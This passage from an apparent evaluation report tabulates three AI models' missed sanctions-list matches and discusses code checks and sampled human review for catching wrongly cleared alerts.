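| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

Using code to decide whether the dates conflict could prevent the misses in the third column. A simple check that the decision follows from the model's own assessment could catch the misses in the last column. Together, these changes would leave 3, 1 and 11 misses, or somewhat more if a model also misjudged the name in some of the date cases.

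The remaining errors concern names. Huyut recommends that people review a sample of the alerts a model clears. In the test, Gemma cleared 1,646 innocent customers and 17 listed ones. A random sample of one in ten would contain fewer than two of the 17 on average. In a real bank, where listed people are much rarer, sampling at that rate might find none for months.
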